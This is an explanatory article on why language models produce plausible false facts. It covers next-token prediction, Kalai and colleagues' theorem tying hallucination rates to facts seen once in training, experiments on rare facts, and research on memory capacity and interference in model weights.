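# Why language models make up plausible facts when their memory fails

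## How a language model answers a question from memory

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. When asked about a fact it has not reliably learned, a model often gives an answer that is specific, fluent and false. Researchers call such plausible false statements, presented as fact, hallucinations.

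For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. GPT-5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this was a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, in a mode that writes out its reasoning first, began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up, and Claude's does not fit the four letters. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

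Adam Kalai, the OpenAI researcher who led that work, used the same question in a lecture at MIT. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on the lecture, records two candidates from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They were the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, a real company with the wrong initials, and the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which has the right initials but does not exist.

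### One token at a time

Answering from memory, or closed-book answering, means answering without a web search or a supplied document. The model then relies only on its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned.

Take an easier question, one that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use in their textbook: who wrote *The Origin of Species*? The software first cuts the question into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model runs these through its weights and arrives at one score for every token in its vocabulary, that is, for everything it could possibly produce next. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are u₁, u₂ and so on up to u_V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, then

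p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_V)).

Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words, in which scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The formula always gives every token some probability, because the exponential of any number is positive, and the probabilities always add up to 1. This is true even when all the scores are low. Subtracting 10 from all four scores in the toy example gives exactly the same probabilities.

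For the question about *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. After "Charles", the most likely continuation is "Darwin". This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "Charles" had a probability of 0.9 and "Darwin" then had 0.95, the full name would have a probability of about 0.86.

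This loop never compares the finished answer with a source. The same kind of calculation produces both "Charles Darwin" and "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Once the model has written "Polynomial", a good next token begins with G and often appears with "polynomial", and "Gaussian" meets both conditions. The model also uses this loop to write out reasoning before it answers, which may be why that reasoning did not prevent DeepSeek's error.

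### No record to find missing

The weights get their values mainly in pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and have it predict each next token. At every position they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.8, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. A sentence about Virginia Woolf therefore slightly changes weights that the model also uses for sentences about flowers and square roots, rather than being stored in a slot of its own. The next batch of text changes those weights again.

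Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They added passages about invented subjects, such as the "fortieth government of Mars", to the training text so that the facts would be new to the model. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to certain key phrases. This probability jumped right after the model processed the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. Further exposures raised it again, and part of each gain faded. The models were small and the facts artificial, but the result fits how pretraining works in general. Learning a fact means raising a probability by some amount, not creating an entry at a particular moment.

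When a database is queried for the birthday of someone who is not in it, it returns nothing, and the program can report that it found no record. A language model given a stranger's name followed by "was born on" still returns a full set of probabilities, with most of the probability on months and numbers because those usually follow "was born on". If the weights contain nothing about this person and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets about 0.3%. Whichever date the model produces has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, and it will read exactly like a correct answer.

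The loop can also produce "I don't know", but only as another string of tokens that competes with the dates for probability. A database automatically returns no result when a search fails, whereas a language model needs extra training to decline. An even spread of probability over 365 dates differs from a sharp peak on one of them, so the probabilities may carry some trace of the fact's absence, and developers can try to train a model to decline in response to that trace.

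Many people nonetheless think a chatbot works like a database. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults on how AI works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the poll data, found that 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the accurate description, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. The figures for regular users were similar, at 44% and 27%.

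Technical education does not always dispel the idea either. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students near the end of their degrees at one university why language models hallucinate. Some described a program that searches an internal store of facts and makes something up when it finds nothing. The paper gives no count for this group, only "many" in the abstract and "some" in the results, and plenty of the students' comments correctly named next-word prediction, so the national poll is the better guide to how common the belief is.

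A language model produces right and wrong answers by the same process, which involves no search. The database view wrongly implies that the model searches for a fact, fails to find it, and then covers up the failure. Shoufan and Esmaeil add that people who hold this view may also expect hallucination to disappear once the training data are complete.

### Why the wrong answer sounds right

Training text contains far more examples of grammar than of any particular fact. Every sentence shows how grammar works, and millions of biographies show the form of a birthday (a day and a month, perhaps a year), but an obscure person's birthday may appear once or never. More examples also help only where there is a pattern. A model that has processed enough sentences can produce correct new ones, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has seen. Kalai and colleagues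 make the same distinction, classing spelling, grammar and politeness as learnable, and birthdays and one-off details as not.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, which are all well-formed dates but all wrong. OpenAI's web article on the same research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none of them correct.

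A larger experiment shows how much accuracy can vary within a single model. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models of up to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia alone and tested them on the kind of fact it contains. Accuracy reached 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur together in the text, but was only 7.4% over all the questions. So even after several training passes through an encyclopedia, a model can fail to answer most questions about its contents.

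When a person talks about a subject fluently and in detail, that is some evidence that they know about it, because people who know nothing about a subject usually struggle to do so. Fluent, detailed answers are much weaker evidence that a language model has learned about the subject, because the model phrases them using patterns common to thousands of subjects.

### Some terms

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. For example, it should continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf". Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on questions paired with good replies, and on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. If raters prefer "I don't know" to an invented date, this stage makes that reply more likely.

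A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 70% are right. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily accurate. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right about once in 365 cases, yet almost every date it produces is false.

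Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know what PGGB stands for." Kalai and colleagues would also have accepted a request for more context.

When a model can abstain, its published "hallucination rate" may be either of two measures. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 30%. Its guess rate, the share of wrong answers among the 40 questions it did not get right, is 75%. A model that instead answers 90 correctly and 10 wrongly has an error rate of 10% but a guess rate of 100%, because it never abstained.

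### Errors with other causes

A language model can make false statements even when it does not need to recall anything. A student in the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil asked for a summary of a scientific paper and got one with statistics and references that the paper did not contain. The right material was in the prompt, so the error came from how the model used the text, not from a gap in its memory.

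When a model repeats the old claim that people use only 10% of their brains, the error has a different cause. The model has learned a false claim well because many people wrote it. Horokh and Rizzo call such errors more predictable and therefore less interesting. Kalai excludes them from the mathematical argument by assuming training text without any mistakes, to show that hallucination would arise even then.

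Language models miscount letters because of the way they receive text. Kalai and colleagues give the example "There are 3 Ls in SPELL", when there are two. The model receives the word as one or more tokens rather than as five separate letters, which makes counting the letters difficult even if the word appeared often in training. The researchers also call this error a hallucination, in a broader sense of the word, and attribute it to a poor match between the model and the task.

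Researchers usually call invented facts "hallucinations", but they also use the term for ignored instructions and faulty reasoning. Some prefer "confabulation" for a narrower case. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines a confabulation as an answer that the model produces without enough knowledge to support it, and that may well change when someone repeats the question.

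## The view that the fact was too rare to learn

The simplest account is that a model invents a birthday because its training text never mentioned the real one, or mentioned it too rarely to affect the weights much. This explains why the model lacks the answer, but not why it produces a date instead of "I don't know".

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proved that under certain assumptions a base model that fits its training text well will produce false statements at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in that text is true. Their theorem did not cover questions or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both in the version of the argument that *Nature* published in April 2026.

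The errors come from fitting the model's probabilities to those of the text, whatever program does the fitting, so the argument does not depend on the model generating one token at a time. Because token probabilities multiply, a model that predicts tokens as well as possible also predicts whole documents as well as possible. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI adds that people also produce language one word at a time.

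### Checking a statement and producing one

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. Anyone who can spell will reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?", but no one can judge "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" without already knowing the date. A model that wrote only true statements could in effect do this checking, because it would give high probability to true statements and almost none to false ones. Models should therefore also make errors when they write the kinds of statements that are hard to check.

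The set of all plausible statements of some kind, such as "[name]'s birthday is [date]", divides into the valid statements, V, and the errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| statements respectively. The training text is a sample from a distribution p, which gives each statement its probability of appearing in such text. Since the text contains no mistakes, p gives the statements in E zero probability. The base model produced by pretraining has its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, or the chance that a statement the model produces is false.

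In the checking test, a classifier labels each statement "valid" or "error". Each statement has an equal chance of being true or false. True statements are drawn from p, and false ones are picked from E, where each is equally likely to be chosen. The error rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of statements the classifier labels wrongly.

The language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement "valid" if the probability p̂ it gives the statement is higher than 1/|E|, and "error" if not. This threshold is the probability each false statement would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

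Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and the model has learned the birthdays of 800 of them. The other 200 happened not to appear in the training sample. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 364,000. The model gives each of the 800 learned birthdays a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, so each gets 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all 73,000 statements, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 come up on a fifth of the heads, which is a tenth of all tosses, so err_iiv is 10%. When the model writes, it picks one of the 200 people 20% of the time and nearly always gives a wrong date. Its error rate is 19.9%, about twice the misclassification rate.

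The same relation holds for any model, and the proof only has to follow the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong.

The classifier may accept a false statement. Each false statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model produces each accepted one with probability greater than 1/|E|. Accepted false statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

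It may also reject a true statement. Let B be the set of all rejected statements. The text gives B a total probability of p(B), all of it on true statements, and these mistakes add half of that to err_iiv. If the model's probability on B is within δ of the text's, the model puts at least p(B) − δ there. Very little of this can be on true statements, because B contains at most |V| of them and the model gives each at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must be on false statements.

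Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

In the example, |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%, and δ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 19.7% on the error rate, just under the true rate of 19.9%.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements that the classifier accepts. It is the difference between how often the model's output falls in T and how often real text does, and anyone with access to the probabilities can estimate it by counting both. Calibration here is measured against the text, which differs from the everyday idea of having the right degree of confidence in an answer.

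A model can avoid the errors the bound requires only by letting δ grow. Suppose the model in the example wrote only about the 800 people whose birthdays it had learned. It would make no errors, but all of its output would fall in T, compared with 80% of the text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would drop below zero. Pretraining penalizes such a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to new text from the same source. That text will mention the other 200 people, and the model gives those statements a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite.

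Kalai and colleagues generalize this point by multiplying the model's probability for every statement in T by the same factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As s moves away from 1, the average penalty changes at a rate of exactly p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If 90% of the model's output is in T but only 80% of the text is, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the penalty. Training that can make this adjustment will therefore keep making it until δ is close to zero. The adjustment requires no knowledge of any fact, and even a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

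Some older evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI plotted the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions against how often it was right. The two agreed closely for the base model and much less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the plots but noted that choosing among A, B, C and D differs from generating facts. They also warned that calibration over facts may be intractable to measure, because any fact can be worded in very many ways. So the case that δ is small in a large model depends mostly on the argument about the penalty.

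### Counting the facts that appear once

Nobody can run the checking test on every birthday in the world, so err_iiv is hard to measure. For facts that follow no pattern, a simple count can take its place. Alan Turing devised the count, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing wanted to estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be of a kind not yet in the sample. He estimated it as the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once.

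We can see why this works by setting aside one statement at random from a sample of 10,000 about birthdays. It will be new, compared with the other 9,999, exactly when it concerns a person who appears only once in the sample. If 2,000 of the statements are like that, the chance of setting aside a new one is 20%, and a fresh statement from the same source has almost the same chance of being new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is a share of statements, not people, so fifty mentions of Einstein's birthday count fifty times in the total.

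The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement to the article, then uses a neat trick. If a person's birthday never came up in training, nothing about the finished model depends on it. One can therefore imagine drawing the correct date at random after training has ended. Against a date chosen that way, no classifier does better than a coin toss. It mislabels half of the missing mass on average, so twice its misclassification rate is at least the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability at least 99%,

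err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set (364 for birthdays). The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. N is the number of training examples, and the term that contains it allows for an unlucky sample.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The small terms in their formula lower this bound to 18.9% minus δ with a billion training examples, and to 7.7% minus δ with a million. The rule of thumb is therefore a good approximation only when the training set is large.

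The theorem uses the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many others never appeared, and a model can get all the facts that appear once right. The supplement describes a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. This learner memorises every date in its training data, including those that appear once, and chooses at random for people who never appeared, so all its errors concern those people.

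The same analysis explains why the model gives a date instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues let the training text contain abstentions, at whatever rate people write them for each question. The calibrated learner copies that rate whether or not it has the answer. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a model that imitates their text will abstain about as rarely as they do. The analysis implies that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions to it would not resolve most hallucinations.

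Country capitals are the opposite case. They appear over and over in the training text, so the singleton rate and the bound are both practically zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. The same is true of famous people's birthdays, but an obscure person's dates may appear in one obituary and nowhere else. Kalai and Vempala prove that the bound holds separately for each type of fact, so a model can be nearly perfect on capitals and unreliable on birthdays. One of their examples is a post about someone having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and why. If half of all such posts appear only once, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model writes about should be false.

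A larger training set does not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. New text repeats some old facts but also adds new ones that appear only once. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text, which leaves more facts with only one mention.

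### What the bound leaves out

The theorem applies to calibrated base models answering questions about arbitrary facts. It assumes that the correct answers follow no pattern. This assumption fails if, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model could then predict tomorrow's lunch. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when this second assumption fails, though users who mostly ask about famous people could lower the rate.

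The theorem does not show that every possible system must make things up. The OpenAI preprint describes a trivial counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text.

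Post-training can push a language model in the same direction. If the model in the birthday example abstained for all 200 people it had no date for, its error rate would fall to zero and δ would rise to 0.2. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain, though other researchers have offered proofs of inevitability on different grounds. The rarity argument explains why a base model invents birthdays. If an assistant still invents them after post-training, there must be a further reason, such as how developers score their tests.

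### A test on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Their facts were film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records far more than others, then drew 10,000 statements to train each model. They varied how unequal the repetition was to set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose across that range, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

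The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus the miscalibration. Miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, which kept the bound from rising as much, so an increase of only half a point of error for each point of singleton rate can still fit the theorem. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied widely between kinds of model, so they treat the theorem as a guide to whether errors will rise or fall rather than as a formula for predicting error rates.

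They then trained four neural networks, from the older T5 and GPT-2 families, on 10,000 fictional biographies they had generated. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. Singleton rates ran from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns made calibration worse on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last part of training, with the singleton rate at 27.65%. In the smallest T5 model, the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. This fits the theorem, which allows a lower error rate when miscalibration (δ) is larger. But in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, repetition at the end of training raised the rate of false statements, and repetition at the start lowered it by 8 to 10%.

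A user would probably not notice the improvement. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in biographies that the models wrote freely, where a model can avoid errors by sticking to people it has learned well. It can't do that when asked about a particular person. They tested this case separately by having the models complete prompts such as "[name]'s birthday is", and the repetition made little difference. Ordinary training without the repetition kept slowly reducing these errors, while false statements in free writing remained common.

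Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating their theorem. It supports the direction of the relation in small models and with artificial facts. The study lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, so the reviewers seem to have been the people whose theorem the study tested.

### Facts that appear ten times

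Researchers had linked rare facts to wrong answers before there was a theorem about the link. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. If the question was where Dante was born, they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

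Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether questions about rare facts are just harder. First, they found that people who had the relevant background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Second, they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a selection of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents had made the difference.

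In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions and used the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often people write about it. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3, which was far larger, scored 19%. Even these scores probably overstate what the models remember, since some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour.

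Making models larger helped mostly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with size, but so slowly that they estimated a model would need around a quadrillion weights to be competitive. Those models are now old, and such long extrapolations deserve little trust. Still, newer models also have difficulty with obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and accuracy ranged from 37% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of this research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) add that current tests tend to hide how models do on rare facts. That could easily happen, since the small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia did far better on the best-covered questions than overall.

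These results concern a different situation from the theorem's, though they are often taken to support the same view. The theorem is about facts that the training text never stated, which no method of learning could recover. BLOOM failed about three quarters of the time on facts for which the training text had about ten relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 such documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, so ten documents would include about three usable statements of the fact. The ideal learner in the supplement needs only one. Most of BLOOM's errors on these questions must therefore have another cause. Either training did not store the fact properly in the weights, or the weights held it and the question did not trigger its recall. Badhe and colleagues also trace such errors to both training and use.

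"Too rare to learn" therefore covers two cases. If a fact never appeared in the training data, the model cannot have learned it, and the theorem explains why a base model will still produce an answer. If the fact appeared a few times, it was there to learn, and the experiments show that these models usually failed to learn it or to recall it. Rarity contributes to the error in both cases, but is enough to explain it only in the first.

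### The puzzle of invented references

Books and articles are a clear example of the second kind of failure. People publish to be read, so a typical article appears on its author's web page and CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of later work. Kalai and Vempala note that even papers nobody cites are usually listed in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, so their theorem gives no reason to expect many false references.

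Yet invented references were among the first hallucinations to become notorious. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine after submitting research that cited nonexistent court cases. Language models similarly invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. DeepSeek also placed it at Harvard and Llama at MIT, though Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon.

Kalai and colleagues correctly reply that this does not contradict their result, because the theorem sets a minimum error rate and no maximum. They attribute the extra errors to the neural network being a less reliable store than a database of titles built from the same training text. The theorem about checking allows for this, because a classifier can fail for reasons other than missing data. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no basis for choosing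 between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer is more than two words back. If both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

The reply saves the theorem, but it means that rarity no longer explains invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. The theorem's minimum for these errors is nearly zero, which is compatible with any number of them but doesn't explain why they occur. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested in 2023 that limited capacity might be to blame, since the weights have to hold a great deal besides titles. They also observed that it makes sense to let a model consult a database of facts while it writes, even if everything in the database comes from the model's training text. The database wouldn't help if the weights had kept everything in that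 text.

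## The view that facts are stored with loss

A second explanation is based on limited capacity, which Kalai and Vempala suggested as a cause of invented references. On this view, the training text contained the fact and training changed the weights because of it, but the change was too small or too blurred to bring back the right answer. Similarly, a heavily compressed photograph keeps the outline of a street but loses the number on a door, leaving plausible smudges in its place rather than a blank.

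Lossy storage could explain why BLOOM failed on most of the facts that its training text stated only a few times. It could also explain why models make up the titles of articles that several indexes list, since an exact title takes far more information to store than a date.

### Many facts in the same weights

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, bring together earlier research on how a network answers a question about a person. An early layer combines the tokens of the name into one vector, a list of numbers that stands for that person. Later layers add vectors that carry information about the person, and a final layer picks out the requested fact, such as the employer. The information comes largely from the feed-forward layers, which often contain thousands of units each. Each unit compares the incoming vector with its own pattern. The better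 the match, the more of a second vector the unit adds to the result. Researchers call such a layer an associative memory because a key (the name) retrieves a value (the employer).

A simplified associative memory shows why facts interfere with one another. It has one grid of weights, W, and stores each pair of key k and value v by adding it to that same grid. If every key has length 1, looking up person j gives

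W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ,

where the sum runs over everyone else in the memory. The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other people, and each of them contributes in proportion to how far their key overlaps with kⱼ. The interference vanishes if all the keys are at right angles. But a space of 64 dimensions has room for only 64 directions at right angles to one another, and two random directions in it typically overlap by about an eighth. Real feed-forward layers are more complicated, and training adjusts the keys and values to reduce the interference, but they too hold many more facts than they have units.

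If the name is not stored in the memory, the first term disappears and the interference remains. The memory cannot return nothing, and instead returns a blend of what it holds for people with similar keys. Zucchet and colleagues expect that storing more people in the same number of units would push the keys closer together and make unknown people harder to tell from known ones, though they did not test this.

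To test whether different people's facts share weights, the researchers trained a model on facts about 64,000 invented people and then on facts about a group of new ones. Within a few hundred training steps, the model could no longer recall much of what it had learned about the original people, though it had learned very little about the new ones. The attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the stored facts. A toy network with a single layer of 256 units and no attention behaved the same way. Further training on people already in the training data did not cause this loss.

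The feed-forward layers can't be the only store, however. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed these layers from some models and found that the models could still hold about as many facts after long training. They also rounded each weight to 8 bits without losing any of the knowledge. The models held about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a quarter of what an 8-bit number can hold, so Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the knowledge must be packed very compactly across all the layers.

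### How much the weights can hold

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. If a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, storing it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits.

To measure capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored and divided this by its number of weights. After enough training, the result was close to 2 bits per weight for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

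"Enough training" meant that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight, and it was lower still in models built like LLaMA and Mistral, two families of open models. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Much of the loss disappeared when a special token marked the start of every useful passage, as a web address such as wikipedia.org might do in practice.

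Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern and so can be predicted only by memorising them. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. With real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they stored less about individual passages and more about general patterns.

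*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. For question answering, the lower end is probably the better guide, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use in new wordings, while Morris and colleagues counted any information about the exact strings.

Even at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights has room for about 1.6 billion birthdays, enough for a fifth of the people alive. That assumes the model stores nothing else and training included each birthday 1,000 times. Neither condition is close to true in practice. BLOOM's training text seems to have contained about three usable statements of each fact that BLOOM usually got wrong. A model with plenty of unused capacity can therefore still store facts with loss, because training did not repeat them enough.

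### False confidence arrives with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues followed a model through training to see when it starts to make confident errors. The model had 44 million weights and was trained on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six details. The researchers reworded and reordered the biographies so that the model had to learn the facts rather than the sentences. They left another 16,000 people out of the training data.

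The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was, for example how the birthplaces were spread over 800 cities. It then went through a long plateau during which it could not connect any person with any detail. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, the model began to learn about individuals.

On the plateau, the model's predictions about people who weren't in its training data were as good as any model's could be. It spread its probability over all the possible answers according to how common they were. Soon after it began to learn about individuals, it put too much probability on particular wrong answers for people who weren't in the data. The ability to connect a name with a city seems to have operated on every name, including those for which the model had learned no city. Training didn't discourage this because it never included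 those people.

A full memory can't have caused the model's confident errors about people who weren't in its training data. Six details of the kind used here take about 59 bits per person, so all 64,000 people need fewer than 4 million bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per weight in a model of this size. A similar run with 83,000 people reached nearly 98% accuracy on people in the training data, so the model could recall almost everything it had learned.

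The model was less confident in these errors than in its correct answers. It gave its top answer a lower probability on average and spread more probability over the alternatives. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that one can detect such errors to some extent. A theorem from 2026 suggests that detection may be much harder in a model that really is short of memory.

### Why a full memory should accept falsehoods

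Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask why a model short of memory would make things up, when it would seem natural to forget some facts and answer "I don't know". In their setting, the facts are random, the training data contains every true fact, and every other plausible statement is false. No facts are missing, so the singleton rate has no role. Only memory is limited.

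The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The penalty is −ln(score) for a true statement and −ln(1 − score) for a false one. Suppose the model gives a high score to all n facts and to a share q of the false statements. How much memory does it need?

We can find out by counting. Each state of the memory gives high scores to one particular set of statements, about a share q of all the plausible ones. A random list of n facts lies entirely inside that set with a probability of about qⁿ. To cope with every list that could have been the true one, the memory therefore needs at least 1/qⁿ different states, which takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. With q* for the share under the best use of the memory, this gives

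bits per fact = log₂(1/q*).

Computer scientists have known this formula since 1978 from work on filters, which are compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list. The best-known kind, the Bloom filter, accepts every item on its list but also a small share of items that are not on it.

If a model stored 5 bits per birthday, a figure invented for illustration, q* would be 1/32, and the model would rate about 11 of the 364 wrong dates as highly as the right one. Each extra bit would halve that number. It would fall to about one at 8.5 bits per birthday, but no finite number of bits would bring it to zero. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only when true statements are a vanishingly small share of the plausible ones.

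A programmer can build a table of birthdays that uses about 8.5 bits per person and returns the right date for everyone in it. The table saves space by not recording the names. If someone looks up a person who isn't in the table, it still calculates a position from the name and returns whatever date comes out. Five extra bits per person, used as a check on the name, would detect 31 out of 32 people who aren't in the table, but those bits couldn't be used to store more birthdays.

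A filter can only accept or reject a statement, but a language model can give intermediate scores, such as 0.9 for facts and 0.5 for doubtful statements. Guo and Li prove that under their penalty this wastes memory. For any given memory budget, the best arrangement is to give every fact the same score x*, give a share q* of the falsehoods exactly that score too, and give all the other falsehoods zero. Any difference between the scores of facts and falsehoods is information about which is which, and storing that information uses part of the budget. The model does best when it uses its memory to rule out some falsehoods completely and doesn't try to separate the rest from the facts.

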